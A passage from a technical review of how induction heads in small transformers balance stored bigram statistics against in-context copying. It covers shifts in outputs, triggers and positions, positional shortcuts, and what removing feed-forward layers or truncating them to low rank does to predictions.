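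Each of the 1,000 test prompts repeated a capital A followed by one word, B_1, then repeated A followed by another word, B_2, and ended with A. The model had learned neither pair as global knowledge. Wang and Sato varied how often each pair appeared. As the share of "A B_1" rose, the model predicted B_1 more often, and its preference switched from B_2 to B_1 when the counts were nearly equal. This agrees with the formula's use of shares. Because B_1 always came first, the switch near equal counts also suggests that the order of the pairs mattered little.

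In some cases the model instead predicted a country from its stored statistics, the third possibility in Corollary 1. This happened more often when the two counts were equal, which the formula can explain. Suppose the stored probabilities are 0.8 for the usual country and 0.0002 for both B_1 and B_2. The model then predicts B_1 over the usual country only if B_1's in-context contribution exceeds ln(0.8/0.0002), or about 8.3. With τ_3 = 12, that contribution is 12 if B_1 was the only successor of A, so the model copies B_1. If B_2 appeared equally often, B_1 and B_2 each get only 6, and the model predicts the usual country.

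Stored predictions also became more common when nearly all the pairs in the prompt were the same. This is harder to explain because the in-context contribution should be strongest then. Wang and Sato suggest that one of the two words may have such a low stored probability that the model predicts the usual country even with the full τ_3. The model could still predict the other word, which has a higher stored probability, when that word was the more frequent one. But their construction assigns the same ε to all unseen pairs, so this explanation works only if the trained model stored different values for them. They did not measure τ_3 or these stored values in the trained model, so the explanation is untested.

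The prompts could not have occurred in training, because B_1 and B_2 could follow A only if A was a trigger, and a trigger has just one output per sequence. The training distribution therefore does not determine a correct answer. The experiment mainly tests how the model combines two conflicting pieces of in-context information, with the stored country as a third option. A direct test of the threshold would keep the context fixed and vary the stored probability of the copied token.

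### Conflicts in pretrained language models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested what 31 pretrained models predict when the context contradicts a stored fact. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Across 47,299 such prompts, the models gave the memorized capital in 30% of cases on average. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly gave at least 85% of the capitals when the prompt contained no false statement, so for these models the false statement usually contradicted a stored fact.

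Some of the results fit the idea that better-learned facts are harder to override. Larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often. Of the 31 models, 17 also gave it more often when the prompt was about a country that appears more often in text. The largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, showed no frequency effect, possibly because it had learned even the rare facts well.

Other results do not fit a formula with one stored term and one fixed copying strength. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points, possibly because the wording affects whether a simple induction head can copy the answer from the context. If the prompt ends with "The capital of Poland is", the head can copy "London" because "is" has already occurred before it, but a prompt ending with "A:" has no such match.

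Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also changed how often models gave the in-context answer. In Pythia-2.8B, about 128 tokens on plant biology raised the rate from 29% to 93%. In some models of other families, similar text lowered it by more than 25 percentage points. The formula for the two-layer model predicts no effect from such text as long as the text doesn't change the successors of the final token.

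In deep networks, later layers can also use and change the output of earlier layers, so separate contributions need not be additive. Fouilhé and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which attention heads could switch between supporting the context and supporting memory when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The effects of several interventions in that work were not necessarily additive either.

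## When the output tokens change between training and test

Suppose a model trains on sequences where ordinary outputs usually follow the triggers, such as h after t, and then must complete one where z keeps following t. The rule "repeat what followed the trigger" still works, but the stored bigrams favor h, and training included few examples of copying z. Bietti and colleagues tested this kind of shift in their simplified two-layer transformer, with 128-dimensional embeddings and three random triggers per sequence.

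Bietti and colleagues trained one model with outputs drawn uniformly from the 65 characters. For another model, they drew each output from the trigger's bigram distribution, π_b(·|q), so the trigger t was often followed by h and almost never by z. They measured the in-context accuracy of both models on both kinds of sequences. The model trained on uniform outputs did well on both. The model trained on bigram outputs was less accurate when the test outputs were uniform. The accuracies are plotted, but the text gives only the direction of the difference. The shift from bigram to uniform outputs is large, because 26 of the 65 characters are capitals, so 40% of uniform outputs are letters that rarely follow a lowercase letter in ordinary text.

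Even an ideal predictor would lose some accuracy after training on bigram outputs. The first letter after t has the same distribution there whether or not t is a trigger, so a single "t m" provides no evidence that t is one. If, as in the earlier calculation, the prior odds that t is a trigger are 0.05 and its usual successor h has a probability of 40%, the ideal predictor still predicts h at the second occurrence of t and copies from the third onward, however unusual the output. After training on uniform outputs, it would copy a one-in-a-thousand output from the second occurrence. The difference is one prediction per trigger, or about one in 14 predictions for a trigger that makes up 6% of a 256-token sequence. A much larger gap would have to come from how the model stores and combines its two predictions.

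### Harm at test time and harm during training

At test time, a copied token has to overcome the logit lead that the model has stored for the usual successor. This lead over unusual tokens is larger after training on bigram outputs, because training on uniform outputs gives every token a minimum stored probability. Suppose t is a trigger in 5% of sequences and z follows an ordinary t once in a million times. If W_F matches the training frequencies, the usual successor h leads z by 6.2 logits after training on uniform outputs and by 12.9 after training on bigram outputs.

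The bigram memory may also weaken the head during training, by predicting the outputs so well that little gradient reaches W_O^2 and W_K^2. The recall probes fit this account, since bigram outputs lowered recall for these two matrices but not for W_K^1, which is useful whatever the outputs are. The head itself was therefore worse, so opposition at test time cannot be the whole explanation. But Bietti and colleagues offer the reduced gradient only as a possible cause, along with the lower diversity of bigram outputs.

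A rough calculation from Lemma 2 suggests that diversity matters more for W_O^2. If attention is still uniform and W_F already matches the frequencies after a trigger, the gradient that links an attended letter to the prediction of that letter is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the letter's share of the trigger's outputs. The factor p reflects the number of examples, and 1 − p is the error that W_F leaves. For h, with p = 0.4, W_F removes 40% of the signal. For a rare letter with p = 0.001, the kind that causes errors at test time, W_F removes only 0.1%, but bigram outputs include the letter about 15 times less often than uniform outputs do.

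The cause of W_K^2's lower recall is less clear. Both models had the same distribution of triggers, so a lack of trigger examples cannot explain it. Smaller prediction errors could explain it, but so could a weaker W_O^2, because W_K^2 receives its gradient through W_O^2.

Experiments on a related task give more direct evidence that a stored prediction can keep an induction head from forming. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports experiments with two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K bigram models, each with its own table of transition probabilities between ten states. A transformer can memorize the K tables and identify which one generated the sequence, or it can use an induction head to estimate the table from the sequence. Only the induction head works for tables absent from training, and it formed only when K was above about 94.

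The proposed explanation is that two circuits compete during training. If the prediction is a weighted mixture of the two, training shifts weight toward the circuit that currently gives the correct token more probability, and the other circuit's gradient shrinks along with its weight. Two interventions supported this account. Slowing only the learning of the previous-token step roughly doubled the number of tables needed for an induction head to form. Giving the model the identity of the table that generated the sequence, which speeds up memorization, raised that number about tenfold. However, the memory in these models can select the right table for each sequence, so it can compete much more strongly than W_F, whose single table cannot reliably predict a trigger's output.

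Swapping W_F matrices between models could separate the two kinds of harm in the task of Bietti and colleagues. An experimenter would train two models with the same frozen embeddings, one on uniform outputs and one on bigram outputs, then swap their W_F matrices and test both on uniform outputs. If the head from the bigram-trained model copied well with the other model's W_F, its earlier errors came from its original W_F opposing it at test time. If it still failed, the head had learned poorly. The test would be cleanest if W_F received only the current token's embedding, because W_F can otherwise start to use the head's output late in training.

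Another training run, with outputs drawn independently of the trigger at their overall frequency in the bigram-output data, could show why the head learned poorly. Each letter would be an output as often as before, but W_F could no longer predict it well from the trigger. Higher recall would support the reduced-gradient hypothesis, while equally low recall would suggest that the training outputs weren't varied enough.

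### A guarantee for unseen outputs

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove that a one-layer model can copy tokens that were never outputs in training. Their Theorem 3.3 covers the task without the generic token τ. At test time, a new token y, which is neither a trigger nor a training output, follows the trigger. After t steps of normalized gradient descent with step size η, the model gives y a probability of at least

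exp(ηt) / (exp(ηt) + N − 1)

where N is the vocabulary size. The probability is at least 1/2 once t ≥ ln(N)/η. For N = 60 and η = 0.1, this takes 41 steps, and reaching 99% takes 87.

In the proof, the attention matrix λ E(q) Ẽ(q)^T gives a score of λ to every position that follows the trigger q and zero to all others, whatever token the position holds. The value matrix is the identity, so the head passes on the embedding of the new token y unchanged. The unembedding matrix turns this into a logit of λC for y, where C is the number of times y has followed q, and all other logits are zero. The bound follows because each training step raises λ by η and C is at least 1.

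The growth rate of λ is correct only for a single trigger. With |Q| triggers that have equal gradients, normalization divides each step among them, so every strength grows as ηt/√|Q|. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang derive this rate themselves in an earlier proof. For five triggers, reaching the guarantee of 1/2 takes about 92 steps instead of 41.

The bound does not depend on the number of training outputs, and would hold even if training had used only one, because training adjusts only how strongly each trigger matches. The identity value matrix can copy any token from the start, and the feed-forward matrix is fixed at zero, so no stored bigrams interfere with the copy. The theorem therefore shows that a learned match can work for new outputs when copying is built in, but not that a model would learn to copy them.

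Their Theorem 4.4 covers the noisy task, in which the feed-forward matrix stores the link from the trigger to τ. The trained model predicts an unseen output with probability close to 1 − α and τ with probability close to α, which are the correct values. The global memory is harmless here, but the form prescribed for it cannot store a preference for familiar outputs over new ones.

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained 13 model variants with four output tokens and tested them on other output tokens. The six variants that kept the prescribed form for all matrices generalized to the unseen outputs, and the other seven did not. Six of those seven had freely trained value, attention and feed-forward matrices, and their loss on unseen outputs grew without limit during training. In the seventh, only the attention matrix was freely trained. Its feed-forward matrix was zero in the task without τ, so stored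 bigrams cannot explain its failure there.

Learning the copying step is a separate difficulty. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) study the simplest copying task in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, where the model must repeat a single input token. They train an attention layer, with no feed-forward layer, on examples such as A → A and B → B and test it on D → D. With only one input token, the attention weight is always 1, so only the product of the value and output matrices matters. Early updates to this product store the training pairs. In high dimensions, the embedding of D is nearly orthogonal to the embeddings of the training tokens, so the loss on D hardly falls at first.

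Adding a trainable multiple of the identity, bI, to the product solves the problem, because raising b so that the model copies A also makes it copy D. Both results concern only the start of training, but the same limitation applies to W_O^2, which stores a separate pair for each output. If z is never an output, training on predictions after triggers does not teach W_O^2 to link an attended z to the prediction of z, and the gradients from those predictions push the logit of z down.

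New output tokens can also disrupt the first layer. Wang and Sato note that in their model with relative positions, the induction head does not activate for out-of-distribution tokens, because W_K^1 stores the link to the previous position separately for each token. For these tokens, only a model with absolute positions can still attend to the previous token.

### Which outputs the stored bigrams help or hurt

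The effect of stored bigrams depends on how likely the test output is under π_b and on how varied the training outputs were. The table shows the results of the calculations above for random triggers, again with a usual successor that has a probability of 40%.

| Test output | After training on bigram outputs | After training on uniform outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The usual successor | They help: W_F predicts it even if the head is weak | They help, though a strong head needs little support |
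| A common alternative (10%) | They hurt slightly: the usual successor leads by 1.4 logits | They are usually harmless, because a strong head exceeds this lead |
| A rare token (0.1% or less) | They hurt: the lead is 6 logits or more, and the head had few such examples | They are harmless if the head can exceed a lead of about 6 logits or less |

With fixed triggers and uniform outputs, training does not push W_F to favor any output over the others, so W_F does not interfere with copying any of them. The stored bigrams may also not matter for tokens that were never outputs in training, because the head may fail to copy those tokens even without interference from the bigrams.

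### Varied outputs as a remedy

Bietti and colleagues conclude that more diverse training outputs can improve generalization with little additional training. Their experiment supports this for a vocabulary of 65 characters, all of which can be outputs. Uniform outputs slightly distort the stored statistics. If t is a trigger in 5% of sequences, its ordinary successors keep at least 95% of their usual probability in the stored table. When t is not a trigger, this raises the average loss of W_F's prediction by at most −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.

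Varied outputs do not protect against every kind of shift. For example, Kawata and colleagues find that varying the distance between triggers discourages positional shortcuts.

Training on many different tokens was not enough for models to handle tokens absent from training. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on logic problems. A typical problem gives the rule "if A then B" and the fact A, and asks whether B is true. The model has to write out its reasoning, which requires copying symbols from the problem. The researchers used between 150 and 9,600 symbols in training and kept 100 others for testing. Standard transformers failed when even one symbol in a problem was new, because they had learned not to produce such tokens. The models ignored the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one.

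Lazić and colleagues then added copy attention, a set of heads that send the original input embeddings directly to the output. Like the identity value matrix of Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, this builds the copying step into the model. Models trained on 600 or more symbols could copy a single new symbol early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 symbols kept this ability.

Similarly, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a transformer trained on between about 94 and 7,000 bigram tables first learned to handle new tables, then lost this ability as it memorized the training tables. In both tasks, keeping a general solution required much more diversity than forming one. A test early in training can therefore make a remedy look more durable than it is.

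When all the symbols in a problem were new, copy attention failed at every level of diversity. Lazić and colleagues trace this partly to the output embeddings of the unseen tokens, which had become nearly identical. No training example raises the logit of an unseen token, and each one pushes it slightly down. For gradient descent with weight decay λ, they prove that one step of size η multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' output embeddings by at most

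1 − ηλ + ηr²p

where r is the maximum length of the vector that enters the softmax layer, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. Once r²p is below λ, the embeddings move closer together at every step. With the AdamW optimizer, unseen tokens became similar even without weight decay, so the lemma does not cover every cause.

Even the standard models generalized to new symbols when the embeddings were kept at their random starting values. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked, given enough diversity or copy attention. Lazić and colleagues consider both methods unsatisfactory for general-purpose models, which usually benefit from trained embeddings. The collapse cannot explain the failures in the experiments of Bietti and colleagues or of Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, because both sets of experiments keep the output embeddings fixed.

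Similar embeddings do occur in pretrained models. Google's Gemma 3 models include 99 unused tokens reserved for later applications. In the 1-billion-parameter model, these tokens' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy when the symbols were unused tokens, but fewer than 500 when they were letters or adjectives.

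Building copying into a transformer doesn't have to make ordinary prediction worse. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added two trainable multiples of the identity matrix to each attention head of GPT-2, one for matching tokens and one for copying them. This added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. After training on Wikipedia text, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 16.40 with the change and 16.83 without it.

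## When the trigger tokens or their positions change

A new output token tests the induction head's copying step, while a new trigger tests the step before it, in which W_K^2 matches the current token to the position after its earlier occurrence. In Bietti and colleagues' construction, W_K^2 contains one term for each token in a set Q, which consists of only the triggers if they are fixed, or every token that π_q can draw if they are random.

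In attention maps from a two-layer transformer trained with the fixed triggers a and t, the second-layer head attended mainly to letters that had followed an earlier a or t, and it was inactive on other repeated letters. In a model trained with random triggers, the head was active on every repeated letter, even in a test sequence whose only trigger was L. Bietti and colleagues take the fixed-trigger pattern as a sign that the attention layer holds a memory of its training triggers. The maps don't measure how accurately the model predicts after a new trigger.

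Training on fixed triggers also discourages copying after other tokens. If a token n is never a trigger, the token after it is drawn independently from π_b(·|n) each time. Once W_F matches this distribution, copying an earlier successor of n doesn't improve the prediction on average, and strong copying makes it overconfident. This favors an entry near zero for n in W_K^2. Copying after n could help only early in training, before W_F is accurate.

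### Tracing an unseen trigger

A model trained with t as the only trigger and with uniform outputs is given the sequence "w a n m e a n". The trigger is now n, and the correct prediction is m.

The first layer works as before. With absolute position vectors, W_K^1 matches positions and ignores tokens, so position 4 attends to position 3 and records that n came before m. The second layer fails because its only stored pair links a current t to a record of t, and the embedding of n is nearly orthogonal to that of t. All seven positions get a score of about zero, so each receives about 1/7 of the attention.

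If W_O^2 has strength τ_3 = 6, as in the earlier examples, the head adds 6/7, or about 0.9, to the logit of m. It adds the same amount to the logits of w and e, and twice as much to those of a and n, which occur twice. Suppose n is followed by d in 25% of ordinary cases and by m in 0.1%. The stored logits then put d ahead of m by ln 250, or about 5.5, and the head reduces this lead only to 4.7. The bigram memory determines the prediction because the head contributes almost nothing specific to m. If W_K^2 had stored n and all attention had gone to position 4, the head would have added 6 to the logit of m, enough to put m ahead of d.

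The same shift causes errors after the old trigger. In the test sequences, t is an ordinary token, but in training a random output followed every t, so W_F has no useful statistics for what ordinarily follows it. The head copies whatever followed t earlier in the sequence. Suppose h follows t in 40% of cases and twelve other letters follow it in 5% each. At the second t, the copied letter is correct with probability 0.4² + 12 × 0.05², or 19%. A model that had learned the bigram statistics would predict h and be correct 40% of the time.

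The architecture does not require a separate entry for each trigger. If W_K^2 were a multiple of Φ_1^T, the transpose of the matrix that relabels tokens in the first layer, the score between a current n and a record of n would be proportional to

w_E(n)^T Φ_1^T Φ_1 w_E(n) = |Φ_1 w_E(n)|² ≈ 1

for any token n, including one absent from training. Gradient descent on a few triggers learns only the part of this matrix that concerns those triggers. The trainable identity matrix that Boix-Adserà and colleagues added to GPT-2 for matching tokens works on a similar principle. By contrast, the guarantee that Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang prove for unseen outputs covers only triggers from training, because each trigger has its own adjustable strength.

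### Rare triggers

Bietti and colleagues found that when triggers follow the letter frequencies of Shakespeare, every letter has an entry in W_K^2, but the entries for rare triggers such as capital letters are weaker. A letter that is ten times rarer becomes a trigger in about a tenth as many sequences and occurs about a tenth as often in each of them, so it provides roughly a hundredth as many predictions from which W_K^2 can learn.

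A weak entry can change the prediction even when the match is correct and the recall probe counts it as correct. In a 256-token sequence, a well-learned trigger with a score of 10 puts 99% of the attention on the matching position, while a rare trigger with a score of 5 puts only 37% there. With τ_3 = 6, the head adds 5.9 to the logit of the copied token in the first case and 2.2 in the second. If the usual successor leads by 5.5, the model copies after the well-learned trigger but follows the stored bigram after the rare one.

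A shift toward rare triggers is a milder form of the shift to unseen ones. Using random triggers in training protects against it only to the extent that training has strengthened the memory entry for each token.

### Late positions

Changes in position can disable the induction head even in a model without a bigram memory. Wang and Sato trace one such failure to the previous-token matrix. With absolute position vectors, the link from position t to position t − 1 in the three-step theorem has strength approximately ηαα′ P(t_q = t − 1)/(Tt), where t_q is the position of the first trigger. The factor 1/t appears because position t initially spreads its attention over t positions, so a small change to one score moves only about 1/t as much attention.

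Wang and Sato conclude that the association shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This is right if the first trigger is equally likely to be at any earlier position, which is approximately true in the theorem's setting. The association at position 200 is then about 18 times weaker than at position 10. In the letter task, first occurrences cluster near the start, so the association should shrink faster than 1/t. For a letter that makes up 6% of the tokens, a first occurrence at position 199 is more than 100,000 times less likely than one at position 9.

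Wang and Sato trained a model with absolute positions on sequences of 256 tokens. The recall probe showed that W_K^1 failed to store most associations beyond position 128, although training included those positions.

The gap does little harm if the trigger first occurs early, since the head only needs to find that occurrence. It does more harm if the trigger first appears after position 128, because the record of its output is then an average of all earlier tokens, and the trigger makes up less than 1% of that average.

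Wang and Sato call such sequences contrived, which is fair for common triggers but not for rare ones. If a letter's occurrences are independent and it occurs at least twice in a 256-token sequence, the chance that it first appears after position 128 is about 0.04% for a letter with a frequency of 6% and 14% for one with a frequency of 1%. Rare triggers therefore tend to have both a weak match in W_K^2 and a late first occurrence.

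### Relative positions

Relative position encoding replaces the vector for "position 4" with vectors for distances, such as r_{−1} for "one place back". The previous-token matrix becomes

W_K^1 = Σ_{k∈Q} w_E(k) r_{−1}^T

which links each token in Q to the place before it. Theorem 2 of Wang and Sato gives the strength of this link after one gradient step. Its leading term is proportional to

(ηαα′/T) Σ_t P(t_q = t − 1)/t

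The sum runs over all positions, so early examples also train the link the model uses at late positions. In the experiment with 256 tokens, the model with relative positions stored over 90% of the intended links.

The published formula omits a factor of 1/N that appears in the derivation. The factor arises because a token's link learns mainly from sequences in which that token is the output, and only one sequence in N has a given output. With the factor included, relative encoding still has the advantage at late positions. For N = 65, T = 256 and first triggers spread evenly over the sequence, its leading term is larger than that of absolute encoding from position 14 onward, and about 14 times as large at position 200.

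Wang and Sato also trained both models on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on 256:

| Position encoding | Accuracy, t < 128 | Accuracy, t < 256 | Attention score, t < 128 | Attention score, t < 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 83% | 79% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87% | 90% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Training with absolute encoding never used the vectors for the later positions, so W_K^1 could not learn links for them. Accuracy fell much less than attention, possibly because most triggers had already occurred in the first half.

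The drawback of relative encoding, as Wang and Sato note in their Remark 1, is the failure on unseen tokens described earlier. In the first layer, the token that matters is the output. In the example "w a t m e n t", position 4 holds the output m and has to attend one place back, so the model needs a link for m. This step fails if the output is new. It still works with a new trigger, although W_K^2 may still fail to match that trigger.

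The construction must also include the outputs in Q. They are included automatically when random triggers cover the whole vocabulary, but not when t is the only trigger. A learned bias that depends only on distance, as in the T5 language model, could in principle avoid the dependence on both token and absolute position. Wang and Sato also prove that a three-layer transformer can implement an induction head without position encoding.

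### The positional shortcut

The positional shortcut is another failure that does not depend on bigram memory. In the training sequences of Kawata and colleagues, ℓ irrelevant tokens precede the first trigger and ℓ more separate its output from the second trigger. The second trigger is therefore at position T = 2ℓ + 3, and a model using the shortcut finds the answer from position alone, at (T + 1)/2 = ℓ + 2. The length ℓ varies between sequences, with probability q_ℓ, and the generator draws each sequence's trigger from N_trg possible triggers. It draws the irrelevant tokens independently and uniformly from the non-trigger tokens, so they contain no informative bigrams to store.

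Kawata and colleagues analyze the one-layer model whose input already includes the previous token. After one gradient step on each matrix, the attention matrix contains both solutions. Leaving out terms that mix tokens and positions, their strengths are proportional to:

- positional link for length ℓ: q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3)
- token match for each trigger: (1/N_trg) Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/(2ℓ + 3)

Each sequence length trains its own positional link, but all lengths train the same token match, so varying the length spreads the positional signal over many links without dividing the token signal. Short sequences have more influence because the answer makes up a larger share of the initial average.

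To compare the strongest positional link with the total signal, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio:

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

The formula uses ℓ in place of 2ℓ + 3, since the two are roughly proportional. For two possible triggers and equally likely lengths, the strengths above give:

| Training lengths | Max-sum ratio R | Token match relative to strongest positional link |
|---|---|---|
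| 3 only | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

The last two rows have six lengths each, but the longer sequences have a lower ratio because their values of 1/ℓ are more alike. Kawata and colleagues visualized the learned attention matrix for the first two rows, using a vocabulary of 16 tokens. With length 3 only, a link from position 9 to position 5 was much stronger than the token match, but the token match dominated with lengths 3 to 8.

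Their Theorem 5 turns this comparison into a guarantee for unlimited data, with two thresholds for R, both of order 1/N_trg. The model copies correctly for every combination of distances before and between the triggers if R is below the lower threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal distances if R is above the upper one. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified and assumes that sequences are short compared with the vocabulary size.

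### Choosing the training lengths

Adding lengths can be an inefficient way to lower R. Suppose there are ten possible triggers and R must be at most 1/10. If the lengths are uniform and start at 1, training must include every length up to 12,367, because the sum of 1/ℓ grows only logarithmically. If they start at 10, lengths 10 to 26 are enough.

Kawata and colleagues also calculate which distribution of lengths requires the least computation, assuming that the computation for a sequence is proportional to ℓ². This distribution uses the lengths 1 to N_trg, with probabilities proportional to ℓ, so that every q_ℓ/ℓ is the same. For ten triggers, the average ℓ² is 55, compared with 348 for uniform lengths from 10 to 26. The calculation treats the threshold as exactly 1/N_trg. The proof of the threshold assumes that ℓ is at least 4, so the theorem does not cover lengths 1 to 3.

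### Two kinds of shortcut error

In the one-layer experiments, Kawata and colleagues trained on 8,192 sequences and varied the shortest and longest values of ℓ between 3 and 15. The test sequences had total lengths seen in training, but the first trigger was not at the expected position. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest training length increased.

The theory predicts two kinds of error. In one, the model follows the shortcut and returns the token at position (T + 1)/2. This error was most common when the range of training lengths was narrow.

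In the second error, the model returns the token at position ℓ_min + 2, where ℓ_min is the shortest training length, wherever the second trigger is. This is the leftmost position where an answer occurred in training, and short sequences give that position the strongest signal. The error comes from the mixed terms left out above, which link the trigger token directly to positions. Both errors became rarer as the range of lengths grew. The measured rates include some correct answers, because the token at either position can happen to be the right one.

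A further experiment used a model with three layers, separate key and query matrices, nonlinear feed-forward layers and the AdamW optimizer. The input no longer included the previous token, so the model also had to learn to retrieve it. Greater variety in length again improved accuracy and reduced both errors, though the transition was less sharp. This is evidence that varied distances also have this effect in a more standard model. However, the experiment used only one possible trigger, so it did not test the 1/N_trg threshold. Training also stopped once accuracy on familiar sequences exceeded 90%, so longer training might have changed the solution.

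Kawata and colleagues leave relative encoding to future work. With a single training length, the same kind of shortcut would still be available, because the answer is always ℓ + 1 places back. With several lengths, a one-layer model that uses only distances could not select the right distance, so the shortcut would fail even on the training data.

### Whether more triggers help

In the one-layer experiments, having more possible triggers made generalization harder, as the theorem predicts. Every sequence trains a positional link that works for all triggers, but it trains the token match for only one trigger, so with ten triggers each match gets a tenth of the signal.

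Random triggers let the head respond to more tokens in Bietti and colleagues' bigram task, which seems to be the opposite effect, but the two results concern different tests. Kawata and colleagues test the same triggers at new positions, so additional triggers don't help at test time. The bigram task may test new triggers, and training with a wider choice of triggers gives more tokens an entry in W_K^2. Its triggers also appear at random positions, which rules out this shortcut.

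In both tasks, dividing the examples among more triggers slows the learning of each match. To handle both kinds of shift, a training set would need varied triggers and varied distances, and by the theorem, more triggers require more varied distances.

### Telling the failures apart

The token that a model outputs narrows down the cause of an error:

| Cause | Likely output | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A stored bigram outweighs a working head | The trigger's usual successor | Replace the earlier output: its logit changes strongly |
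| W_K^2 has no entry for the trigger | The trigger's usual successor | Replace the earlier output: its logit hardly changes |
| W_K^1 fails at late positions | The usual successor, if W_F has stored one | Move the first trigger-output pair to an early position: copying returns |
| Shortcut based on the second trigger's position | The token at (T + 1)/2 | Replace that token: the output changes with it |
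| Shortcut to the leftmost answer position | The token at ℓ_min + 2 | Move the second trigger: the model still copies from the same position |

The third case is different if training used fixed triggers. W_F then does not strongly favor any next token after the trigger, so the model is more likely to output a frequent token from the context or the trigger itself.

The first two causes produce the same output, but the replacement test distinguishes them. Suppose we replace m with k in "w a n m e a n". If the head works and τ_3 = 6, the logit of m falls by about 6 and the logit of k rises by the same amount. If W_K^2 has no entry for n, both logits change by only about 0.9, or by about 0.02 in a sequence of 256 tokens.

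## What happens when stored bigrams are removed

If a stored bigram causes an error by outweighing a working induction head, deleting the bigram should restore the in-context answer. In the earlier example, where a model completes "w a n m e a n" with d instead of m, removing W_F would let a working head with τ_3 = 6 give m a probability of 86%. If W_K^2 has no entry for n, removing W_F leaves only diffuse attention. The tokens a and n, which each occur twice, then get slightly more probability than the others, about 7% each.

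If removing stored bigrams restores the answer, that is good evidence that the rest of the network had already found it. Failure to restore the answer is weaker evidence that the network had not found it, because the removal may also have damaged the induction head. Such damage cannot happen in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, where only the unembedding follows W_F, but in a deeper network, later layers take the removed part's output as input.

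### Removing a feed-forward layer from a small model

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the two-layer transformer they had trained on the noisy recall task, in which the generic token τ follows the trigger half the time. They used test sequences without τ, so the correct token followed every trigger. The full model gave τ a probability near 0.5, which matched the training data but not these sequences. Without the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98. The odds of the correct token against τ rose from about 1 to at least 49, a change of at least 3.9 logits.

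The layer had stored something broader than one bigram. When Chen and colleagues fed it each token's embedding separately, it gave τ a high logit after every token, not just the trigger. Training did not penalize this because the loss counted only predictions after the trigger.

The result also depends on the architecture:

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Without the first | Without the second |
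|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | More τ | More correct |
| Nonlinear | Linear | More correct, with the lower loss | More correct |
| Linear | Nonlinear | More τ | More correct |

Removing the second layer helped in all three designs, but removing the first made two of them worse, probably because the induction head in those two relied on the first layer's output, so removing it weakened the head and left the preference for τ in place.

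### When there is no feed-forward layer

Without feed-forward layers, the attention matrices must also store τ. Chen and colleagues reduce this case to a single matrix that receives one of N output tokens and must predict the same token with probability 1 − α and τ with probability α. Their Theorem 3 covers N = 2 and α between 0.2 and 0.4. After long training, the full matrix predicts τ with probability α, but its best rank-one approximation predicts the correct token with a probability that approaches 1.

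A small example shows why. Assume orthonormal embeddings and training from zero, so that the logits after each input sum to zero. If the two outputs are m and k and α = 0.3, the logits for the input m at a late stage might be:

| Part of the matrix | m | k | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 3.00 | −5.15 | 2.15 |
| Component that distinguishes the inputs | 4.08 | −4.08 | 0 |
| Component common to both inputs | −1.08 | −1.08 | 2.15 |

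The whole matrix assigns a probability of 70% to m and 30% to τ. Since τ is equally likely after both inputs, its logit belongs entirely to the common component. The singular values, which measure the size of each component, are 8.2 for the distinguishing component and 3.7 for the common one. A rank-one approximation therefore keeps only the distinguishing component, and the probability of m rises to 98%.

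Chen and colleagues write that the result extends easily to more outputs, with τ in a rank-one part and the correct pairs in the remaining N − 1 dimensions. Under this example's assumptions, the split does extend, but the order of the singular values does not. Late in training, the ratio of the common component's singular value to the others approaches (N − 1)/√(N + 1), which is 0.58 for N = 2, 1.34 for N = 4 and 7.9 for N = 65. With many outputs, truncation would therefore keep the component that predicts τ and discard correct pairs first.

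Chen and colleagues truncated a factor of the first layer's value matrix in the trained two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Keeping 5% of the factor's rank, or 12 of 256 dimensions, improved the predictions only slightly, and keeping 1% ruined them.

### Low-rank truncation in pretrained models

The same operation had already produced a surprising result in pretrained models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method called LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It works as follows:

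1. Choose one weight matrix, such as the input matrix of a late feed-forward layer.
2. Write it as a sum W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T, where the u_i are orthonormal, the v_i are orthonormal, and the singular values σ_i run from largest to smallest.
3. Keep the first terms, up to a fraction ρ of the maximum number, and put the resulting matrix back into the model without further training.
4. Try other matrices, layers and values of ρ, choose the combination that scores best on 20% of the questions, and test it on the rest.

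On CounterFact, a dataset of factual questions, LASER raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 13.1% to 24.0%. Truncating late feed-forward layers helped, while truncating early ones hurt. The gains varied widely between models and tasks. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, a harder set of questions. GPT-J's perplexity on its training data rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0, so ordinary prediction became slightly worse.

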